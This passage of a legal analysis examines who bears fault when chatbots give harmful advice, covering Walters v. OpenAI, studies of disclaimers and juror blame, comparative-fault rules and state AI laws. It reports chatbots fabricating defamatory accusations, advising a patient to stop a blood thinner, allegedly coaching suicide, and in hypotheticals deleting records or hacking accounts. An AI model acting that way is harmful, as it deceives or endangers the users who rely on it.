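The best-known American ruling on an AI company's warnings comes from a defamation case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the think tank AEI, recounts that ChatGPT correctly summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link, it said it could not open documents on the internet. After two more attempts, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money.

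Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to Walters's court papers, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, Riehl then asked for the full complaint, and ChatGPT fabricated that too, with a wrong case number. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason denied a motion to dismiss in January 2024 without giving detailed reasons. On May 19, 2025, after considering the evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment on three separate grounds.

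#### Meaning

Georgia law required a statement that a reader could reasonably understand as describing actual facts. OpenAI's court filing, reproduced by Law360, described a notice below the text box warning of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Another notice, shown when users logged in, included the sentence "It is not intended to give advice."

Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. During the conversation, ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, long before the lawsuit began. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it.

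Walters lost on this point because of what Riehl had read, not because Walters had promised anything. A warning can therefore defeat a claim by someone who never agreed to the terms, even where a waiver cannot, if the claim depends on how the reader understood the AI's words.

#### Negligence and actual malice

Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT when it knew the model would invent facts. Cason replied that this "is not a negligence standard", because it would make a developer liable for any mistake, however much care it had taken (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog). Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading".

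As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, as Starbuck must in his suit against Google. Judge Cason required evidence that somebody at OpenAI had a way of knowing that this particular output was probably false, but nobody there had seen it. The immunity argument succeeded, much as Ayres and Balkin feared, though Walters would have lost even without it.

#### Damages

Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. He had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages. Goldman's blog says the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons, and points out that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which the court judged it.

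### From a false accusation to a stroke

A company sued over medical advice will cite Cason's answer to the claim that releasing an imperfect model is careless in itself. That answer should apply here too, since a reasonable company can still make a product that sometimes errs. But the man with the stroke can accept this and still present evidence that Walters lacked, namely 30 bad answers in 200 tests and a medication check that would have prevented most of them. An outside brief in Walters's own case, quoted in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, similarly suggested examining whether a different design would have prevented the false statements.

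The ruling on meaning applies much less well to the stroke case. A defamation claim depends on what readers believe about somebody else, so the victim suffers little harm if the reader is sceptical. In the stroke case the reader was the victim, and he was injured because he believed the answer. Riehl also had several specific signs that ChatGPT was inventing the document, whereas a patient who gets a fluent answer to an ordinary question about his pills may have only the general notice to warn him.

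AEI praises the ruling for encouraging companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what they read. A journalist can check an accusation before publishing it, but a patient may be using the chatbot because he cannot reach anyone who knows the answer.

This reasoning may also weaken with time. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep assuming reasonable users disbelieve chatbots as people come to trust them at work and at home. Better models would make it harder for companies to rely on that assumption, because a user who has received 500 good answers has a sensible reason to believe the next one.

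### Whether disclaimers appear and work

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested language models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions, asking each one three times. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

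The steep fall in disclaimers on answers to written questions is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included them in 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety. The man with the blood thinner would probably not have seen a disclaimer even in 2022.

Sharma and colleagues also counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They excluded suggestions to see a doctor, although "ask the doctor who prescribed it" would have been more useful to the man than a disclaimer. They tested the models through developers' interfaces, so the results do not cover notices that an app displays around the conversation.

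Those notices may have little effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three ambiguous cases, then showed them an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see one. The trial was too small to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The students also resisted the advice more than people usually do in such experiments, so there was less switching for a warning to prevent.

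*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from the same warning in an experiment with 603 Americans, some of whom read a misleading article on economics. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 invented chatbot replies about health. Forty-one of them thought that bad advice about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. Disclaimers were not consistently linked to wanting a second opinion, but the replies differed in many other ways, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of a disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey, found that some people took disclaimers as a sign of honesty, so a warning might even backfire.

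None of these experiments observed patients deciding about their own medicine. Still, their results fit a wider review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited.

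In court, this research could support the man's argument that a general notice was a poor substitute for a safer design. But if he claims that the company should have displayed such a notice, he must show that it would have changed what he did, and the company can cite the same experiments as evidence that it would not have. He would do better to argue that the company should have warned him specifically about strokes, because these studies did not test that kind of warning.

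### The user's share of the blame

Suppose the man's drug came with a leaflet telling him not to stop taking it without asking his doctor, and he had not read the leaflet. A jury finds the company 70% at fault and the man 30% at fault for a loss of $500,000.

Most American states would apply comparative fault and reduce his damages by his share of the fault, leaving him $350,000. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, for most cases, the District of Columbia keep the older rule of contributory negligence. He would receive nothing there, because any carelessness on his part that contributed to the injury defeats the claim.

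States that compare fault differ on what happens when the user is at least as much to blame as the company. California lets the user recover some damages even if he was 90% at fault. Georgia bars recovery if he was 50% or more at fault, while Florida and Texas bar it only if he was more than 50% at fault.

| The man's share | California | Georgia | Florida and Texas | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
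| 30% | $350,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These figures are for a negligence claim, and a different classification can change them. Maryland does not accept ordinary contributory negligence as a defence to strict product liability, so the man could receive the full $500,000 there if he proved that the chatbot was a defective product. In North Carolina, he would overcome the defence if he proved that the company's conduct was wilful or wanton. Whether he received any compensation, as well as punitive damages, could then depend on the tester's report.

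Florida bars people who were more than 50% at fault from recovering damages for negligence, but it exempts medical negligence claims. A patient who was 60% at fault for a $500,000 loss could still recover $200,000 from a careless doctor, but would recover nothing from a chatbot company unless the court treated the claim as medical negligence.

English courts reduce damages by whatever they think fair given the claimant's share of responsibility. The EU directive lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. Neither rule depends on a contract, so a disclaimer that is void as a waiver can still reduce the user's compensation.

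#### What counts as carelessness

The wording of the warning should affect the percentage. If the chatbot displayed only a general notice, the man's failure to check was a small lapse, because he had no reason to think this answer was dangerous. If the reply included a warning that stopping could cause a stroke and he stopped anyway, a jury could reasonably assign him most of the fault, and might even find that the company had not been careless.

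Some states also recognise assumption of risk, a defence against claims by people who knowingly accepted a danger. For it to apply, the man would have to understand that stopping this drug might cause a clot, and decide to take that chance. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes would not be enough.

*Bexiga v. Havir* (1972) offers a good argument against reducing the user's damages because he failed to mention why he took the drug. A worker crushed his hand in a punch press that had no safety device. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let the manufacturer blame the worker's carelessness, because the device would have protected him from exactly that kind of mistake. The medication check likewise exists to protect patients who do not know which facts matter.

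The same court applied similar reasoning to suicide in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988). A hospital patient had jumped from a window, and the staff could not blame her because their duty included protecting her from herself. The Raines could use this against OpenAI's argument that Adam misused ChatGPT, but they would first have to persuade a California court that OpenAI had taken on a comparable duty. That is much easier to show for a hospital that has admitted a suicidal patient.

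### When a warning counts against its author

Walters cited OpenAI's warnings as evidence of its fault, because the company kept telling users that its statements were unreliable. "It is hard to imagine a case where the defendant showed more awareness", he argued in a passage quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. His brief compared the company to a gossip who begins, "Now this may not be true, but…"

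The comparison works well for ordinary negligence, because a warning shows that whoever wrote it knew of some risk. OpenAI could hardly tell a court that nobody could have foreseen a wrong answer. In a failure-to-warn claim, the warning would also help to prove that the danger was known, and the parties would then argue about whether the warning was clear enough.

A general notice proves much less about recklessness, because it does not show whether anyone knew about the blood-thinner failure. A more specific notice would show this. If the company had written on a help page in May that its chatbot "may advise stopping medication without asking why you take it", that warning and the tester's report from March would together be strong evidence that the company understood the danger two months before the stroke.

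Courts should be careful about inferring recklessness from a specific notice, because a specific notice is also the kind most likely to help a patient. If it automatically proved recklessness, lawyers would advise companies to publish only vague notices. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code would not solve this problem, because it protects improvements made after an injury, and this notice came before the injury.

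A jury can treat the notice as proof of what the company knew and still consider what else the company did. The notice is evidence of care if the company published it while building the medication check, which wasn't ready until August. But if the check was ready in May, and the company published a help page instead because the extra question annoyed users, the same words would support a claim for punitive damages.

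## How the public and jurors assign blame

A judge can explain to jurors what negligence and recklessness mean, but jurors also bring their own ideas about who deserves blame. The psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe how people usually reach such judgments. They call their account the Path Model of Blame because it divides into two paths, depending on whether people think the harm was intentional:

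1. People notice that something happened that broke a norm.
2. They look for a person or group that caused it. If they find none, they may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. They decide whether that person or group acted intentionally.
4. If so, they consider the reasons. Self-defence reduces the blame, and greed or revenge increases it.
5. If not, they ask whether the person should have prevented the harm (obligation) and whether he could have (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm.

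Suppose a dentist tells a patient to stop taking his blood thinner. If people think the dentist wanted to hurt him, they will want to know why. If they think the dentist forgot to ask about the patient's heart, they will consider whether asking was part of the dentist's job and whether the dentist knew enough to ask.

| Legal grade of fault | Closest part of the Path Model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
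| Purpose | Intentional harm, judged by the reasons | Courts mostly ignore motive when deciding liability, except in defences such as self-defence |
| Knowledge | Unclear | Tort law counts near-certainty as intent, but everyday usage varies |
| Recklessness | Unintentional harm, with a stronger obligation because the person knew of the risk | The law treats it as a separate grade |
| Negligence | Unintentional harm, judged by obligation and capacity | Very little |
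| Strict liability | None | A company that could not have prevented the harm deserves no blame but may still have to pay |

Knowledge is hard to classify because people disagree about whether foreseen but unwanted side effects are intentional. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a chairman who approved a profitable programme, knowing that it would harm the environment and not caring. Although the chairman had not wanted the harm, 82% of participants said he caused it intentionally. Guglielmo and Malle later found that many people chose "knowingly" when given that option. Jurors may therefore readily accept the claim by the Raines' lawyers that OpenAI committed "intentional misconduct", even though tort law defines intent more narrowly.

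In this model, people also blame only those who can understand norms and adjust to them. They do not blame infants, who cannot. A juror who thinks a chatbot can do this could blame the chatbot as well as the parties the law recognises.

### Fault that an AI system cannot bear

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to that extra blame. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, each involving a $100,000 loss. In the first case, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the second, a man fell ill while on a weight-loss plan. In the third, an AI system leaked an unpublished novel, and in the fourth, an AI system deleted a shop's records.

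The participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault, based on lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault in each case three times. In Phase 1 they could assign it to the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. In Phase 2 they learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, so they divided all the fault among the other three. In Phase 3 they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could see the result as they typed.

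In Phase 1, of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. They faulted the system much more often when it had plainly done something, in 39.6% of judgments about the leaked novel and 37.1% of those about the deleted records, compared with 15.6% for the kidnapping and 9.5% for the weight-loss plan.

Three participants divided the fault for the leaked novel identically in Phase 1, but then did different things with the AI system's 15%.

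| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, in Phase 1 | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Kept the others' shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Gave more to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. Their broad measure counts a leak whenever the victim's or the user's percentage of the blame rises noticeably, as in the last two rows. This happened in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). Their narrow measure counts a leak when either percentage rises by more than simple rescaling would explain, as in the last row only. This happened in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

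The narrow measure is better evidence that people treat victims or users more harshly once they can no longer blame the machine. The broad measure makes sense only if the deployer should absorb the AI system's whole share, as an employer would for an employee. The victim's share grew in 40 of the 97 judgments on the broad measure and in 13 of the 95 on the narrow one. No comparison group answered the same question twice, so some of these changes may have come from people reconsidering their answers.

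Even a modest shift of blame to the victim can be expensive for the victim, because comparative fault rules reduce or bar compensation. Shifting blame to the user can also cost the victim money if the user cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let the victim collect the whole award from either. They acknowledge that this would not help when blame shifts only to the victim.

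#### The weight-loss plan

The weight-loss case is the closest of the four to the blood-thinner case, but its facts favor the company much more. A man with obesity asks a fit friend how to lose weight quickly. The friend gets a diet from a chatbot, which warns that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The friend relays both the diet and the warning, and also suggests a weekly 24-hour fast. The man knows he has a kidney condition but ignores the warning, and he ends up in hospital. His doctor says the diet was safe and the fasting caused the harm.

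Once participants could no longer blame the AI system, they gave the man an average of 64.3% of the fault, although the researchers had designed the case to suggest 50%. If a jury agreed on 64.3%, he would recover $35,700 in California and nothing in Florida. Nguyen and colleagues report the deployer's share of the fault for half of the sample, in which 49 of 54 judgments gave the deployer none.

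The Path Model explains these answers well, since the man had read a specific warning and could easily have called his doctor. But the answers are a poor guide to how jurors would judge a chatbot that told a patient to stop a drug without warning him of any risks. One participant first assigned the deployer no fault, then raised its share to 10% because it could have trained the system to ask about existing conditions.

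The harsh view of the patient also fits older research on real jurors. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's book *Business on Trial* (2000), which found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were suspicious of injured people who sued.

#### Seeing a mind in the machine

In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw AI systems as more humanlike blamed the AI system only slightly more, if at all. Participants rated how far the AI systems they used in daily life could plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. The correlations with blame were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and neither was clearly different from zero. Two-thirds of participants thought the systems felt nothing at all. Some still blamed the AI system because it had deleted files without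 checking with anyone, a reason that doesn't depend on believing it has a mind.

#### Money and the limits of the sample

Telling participants about the money changed few of their findings. Among people who learned that a small change in percentages could greatly change the payment, 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group whose rules had no such threshold. One person cut a victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve his compensation, while giving the same reasons as before. Others who crossed a threshold cited a new argument or a fact that was not in the case, and nobody mentioned the money.

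The experiment also supports the Path Model's ranking of fault. When the model predicted that one party deserved more blame than another, participants gave that party at least as much blame in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% when the answers were randomly shuffled. But the researchers gave participants a one-line statement of each party's obligation and capacity. The result therefore shows that people use such facts when given them, but not that they would look for them in weeks of testimony.

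The participants were also unlike a typical jury. They all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken part in at least 100 earlier Prolific studies. They did not hear witnesses or deliberate. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 did not finish it. Every case involved unintentional harm, so the results cannot show how jurors would react to a company that ignored a tester's report, or whether they would award punitive damages.

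### Blaming people and machines for the same act

Other experiments compare a machine with a human. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about a potato farm whose manager, Jarvis, used a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. People fell seriously ill in some versions, while in others rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

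Participants were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say that the human did, even when they could choose the more cautious phrase "had information". Jarvis's knowledge strongly affected how much they blamed him, whichever kind of agent he was. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If they are right, a jury deciding a badly injured plaintiff's case may have little interest in blaming the chatbot.

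In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user (74 to 50 on a scale of 0 to 100) when the user had told it only to make money, but they blamed the user more (87 to 47) when the user had told it to hack the accounts.

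In another version, which is closer to advice, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. An AI that told a person to hack banks scored 57 for blame, while the person who followed its instruction scored 87, as did a person who told an AI to hack banks. These participants would probably take seriously the argument that a user chose to follow a chatbot's advice, although hacking a bank is an obvious crime and stopping a medication is not.

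Carro and Lagnado also added a developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer had never run the tests. The law would usually treat the first as worse because the developer knew of the danger, but participants blamed the developer about equally in both. However, the first version also had a criminal user, who could have attracted some of the blame. Still, the result suggests that the tester's report might matter more to a judge than to a jury. Adding the developer also reduced the blame on an innocent user, but not on the AI.

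Results from other studies conflict on whether machines get more or less blame than people. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and a health care study in which they blamed humans and AI about equally. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both made mistakes. These experiments differ in what the machine did and in who else could be blamed, so an average of their results would be a poor guide to how people blame chatbots.

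People also consider who is responsible for the machine. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) tested chatbots' apologies and found that participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants blamed the programmer, while many thought the human in the conversation had been careless or foolish to continue it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a survey by Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

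### Jurors and doctors who use AI

In malpractice cases, jurors judge a human adviser, and the experiments are closer to real trials. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI tool had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German doctors as participants, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

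| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Gave an unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Gave an unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

These participants did not share legal scholars' earlier concern that a doctor who gives unusual treatment on a computer's advice takes a serious legal risk. In 2020, Americans thought it slightly more reasonable to give the unusual dose with the AI's support than the standard dose against its advice. By 2023 the difference was not statistically significant, and it was not significant among the German doctors either. The gap between the best and worst ratings among Americans also shrank, from 1.90 points to 0.71.

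A real jury would hear experts argue about whether the dose was acceptable, which could make standard care matter again. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded almost half of the American participants for failing a check or not finishing.

Studies of radiologists show that people can blame a doctor more for a mistake when the doctor disagreed with an AI's correct answer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered a case where a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The AI's warning probably made the mistake look easier to avoid, which is what the Path Model means by capacity.

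When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were told how often the AI wrongly cleared scans. A dentist sued after overriding a medication checker would therefore want the jury to know how many of its warnings are false.

The radiologist's routine also affected how jurors assigned blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a March 2026 study of 282 mock jurors, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% of jurors thought he had breached his duty. When he had also read it before seeing the warning, 53% did. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so jurors were crediting him for an extra reading that hadn't helped the patient.

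None of these experiments asked participants to divide the fault between the doctor and the AI's developer. They show how using AI changes a professional's risk, but not how much a jury would make the developer pay.

### The words for what happened

Before a trial, potential jurors may read about a case in words that suggest who was at fault. "Hallucination" and "glitch" suggest that no one caused the error. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student in Michigan to die, and Google described the message as a nonsensical response of the kind language models sometimes give.

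Calling an error a "hallucination" can make it sound less preventable than it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that models make things up partly because common tests, which people chose and can change, reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance.

Plaintiffs' lawyers and officials often describe chatbots in terms normally used for people. In November 2025, two legal groups announced lawsuits accusing ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach". In April 2026, Florida's attorney general treated it as an accomplice in a remark about murder charges.

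News headlines can do something similar, though less dramatically. On October 27, 2026, the day Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI over her death from epilepsy, the *New York Times* published an article headlined "ChatGPT's Advice to Cut Her Seizure Drug Led to Devastating Consequences". The headline presents the advice as the cause, which is one of the main things the parents still have to prove.

Other descriptions make a human or a company the actor. In November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's "misuse" of its product, which makes the user the actor. In a June 2026 opinion piece for Live Science, *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj named the companies and urged American courts to hold them responsible.

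There is good evidence that wording can affect blame when the actor is human. In 2010 the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky asked people about a woman who had accidentally started a fire in a restaurant. Some read that she had ignited a napkin, and others that the napkin had ignited. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay about a third more.

The effect is much less clear when the grammatical actor is a chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that a verb like "says" encourages readers to see ChatGPT as an intentional speaker, but they add that such language may strengthen this impression rather than cause it. Seeing a mind in a machine may in turn affect blame. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which it increased blame for the AI and reduced blame for the human involved,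 whereas Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relationship.

Calling a chatbot a "coach" could therefore help or hurt the company behind it. The word might make the chatbot's behaviour seem more sinister and increase the award, or it might shift blame from the company to the chatbot, which cannot pay. The AI experiments described here changed what the machine did or who else was involved, so they do not isolate the effect of wording. To do that, researchers could give mock jurors the same transcript of the blood-thinner conversation and tell some that the chatbot "hallucinated", others that it "advised" the man, and others that the company's product gave a wrong answer. They would need to ask both how much the company should pay and how much blame the chatbot deserves.

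## The fault standards that lawmakers have chosen

Real jurors, like mock jurors, must apply the standard of fault they are given, but theirs comes from judges and legislators rather than researchers. Recent American laws and bills on AI differ widely in what a company must have intended, known or overlooked before anyone can take legal action against it.

A requirement of intent can also either add to a company's liability or reduce it. Texas created a new ground for liability by forbidding chatbots that a company intended to be harmful, and a law of this kind can leave victims' claims under older law intact. An Illinois bill would have taken older claims away by excusing companies unless they acted with intent.

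### Harm that a company intended

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) has the most demanding fault standard, intent. Section 552.052 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Act in June 2025, and LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025) lists its effective date as January 1, 2026.

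The Texas section would cover a company that built a chatbot to talk teenagers into suicide, but it would be hard to use against the conduct that families have alleged so far. If the Raines prove that OpenAI relaxed its rules to keep people talking, they will have shown that it intended longer conversations, not Adam's death. Tort law would also treat harm as intended if the company knew it was substantially certain, but the word "aims" suggests that Texas requires purpose.

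The wording leaves some doubt about whose aim matters, since the aim grammatically belongs to the "manner" of development. A judge who agreed with Gervais and Nay might therefore look at what the company built the system to do. Rewarding the system for encouraging self-harm would then be enough, even if nobody had admitted that purpose in an email. If the company had instead rewarded it for pleasing users, the encouragement would be a side effect and would not be enough.

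Other sections are even narrower. One forbids developing or deploying a system with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights, so a company that also wanted to make money could argue that it had a second aim.

Only the state attorney general can sue under the Act, although licensing agencies can add sanctions in some cases. He must first give the company 60 days' notice, and he cannot sue if it fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one, or at most $14.6 million for a full year. A bereaved family would receive none of this money, because the state keeps it.

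The Act bars private lawsuits based on it, so a plaintiff probably could not use a violation to prove negligence per se. The man with the stroke could still bring an ordinary negligence claim in Texas, because that provision does not abolish such claims.

Two of the defences fit badly with a rule about intent. The Act presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, which is irrelevant if the state has to prove that the defendant meant to cause harm. A defendant also avoids liability if it discovers the violation through its own testing, but a company would normally know what it intended without a test, unless one team built the system and another tested it. The testing defence does address Ramakrishnan's worry that companies create evidence against themselves by investigating risks, but the text does not require a company to fix what it finds before relying on the defence.

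### Immunity unless the developer was reckless

Illinois senators considered the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), under which a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, a developer would generally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks. Victims who could prove only negligence or a defective design would lose their claims.

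A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

Most bad advice would fall outside this definition. If a chatbot told 150 patients to stop taking their blood thinners and all of them had strokes, there would be enough victims, but no weapon, and each patient would have decided for himself to follow the advice. Advice about weapons could fall within the definition. If a chatbot explained to a user how to make a nerve agent and he poisoned 100 people with it, the victims' families would have to prove that the developer had been at least reckless.

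The threshold would also have the perverse effect of reducing a developer's liability when more people are injured. Suppose the attack seriously injured 99 people, each with losses of $1 million, and the developer had been careless but not reckless. The developer could owe up to $99 million, but would owe nothing if one more person were seriously injured. A legislature might have good reasons to limit liability that could bankrupt a company, but it could cap the total instead of eliminating liability once 100 people are seriously injured.

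The bill adopts the immunity argument almost exactly. It compares the model's conduct with human crimes, including those that require intent, and then excuses a developer that had no intent and was not reckless. It does not define recklessness or specify who has to prove it. The developer would also write the protocol that its immunity depends on, including the thresholds for deciding when a model is too risky.

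Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The phrase overstates the bill's effect, since reckless developers could still have had to pay and smaller harms would have stayed under ordinary law. But the bill would have abolished liability for carelessness in the disasters where the most people need compensation.

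According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page, the Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, after extending the bill's deadline several times. On July 6, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require independent safety audits of such models.

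SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirements begin a year later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that state officials will enforce it and private people cannot sue under it. It could still matter in private lawsuits, because an audit report that warned executives of a specific danger would be much like the tester's report in the blood-thinner case, except that the audit would be mandatory.

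### Fault shared between companies

Colorado's new law compares the fault of the companies involved. It replaces a 2024 act that imposed a duty of care on companies using AI for important decisions about people. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation. The new law drops the duty of care and compulsory impact assessments, and relies mainly on notices, record-keeping and a right to ask for human review.

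The governor approved the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Under section 6-1-1707, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". This rule applies only to claims of unlawful discrimination, not claims about bad advice.

Suppose a landlord uses a scoring system that unlawfully marks down disabled applicants, and a court awards one of them $100,000. If the landlord was 70% at fault and the developer 30%, their shares are $70,000 and $30,000. The developer would owe nothing under this section if the landlord had used the system in a way that the developer had not intended, documented or marketed.

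The section also voids contracts that shift a company's liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other company. This is stricter than the approach of Nguyen and colleagues, who treat the split between developer and deployer as mainly a matter for contract. Under Colorado's rule, a developer with more bargaining power cannot make the landlord pay the whole $100,000.

A general chatbot will usually fall outside the Act. Colorado excludes technology that answers questions in ordinary language if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or health care, and a usage policy forbids using its output for them. The man with the stroke also made the decision about his pills himself, and no company used the chatbot to decide whether he could have treatment.

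Two other provisions would be useful in a law on advice. One prevents a company from using its reliance on an automated system as an excuse for breaking any state or federal law. It would defeat the argument that Rivers understood Air Canada to be making, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The other requires developers to keep version numbers and lists of changes for at least three years. If it covered chatbots, the man's lawyer could identify the model that had answered him, though she might still be unable to run it.

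The Act creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure rules. But it expressly preserves product liability law, so an injured user in Colorado can still try to prove that a chatbot was defective.

### Fault with a presumed link to the harm

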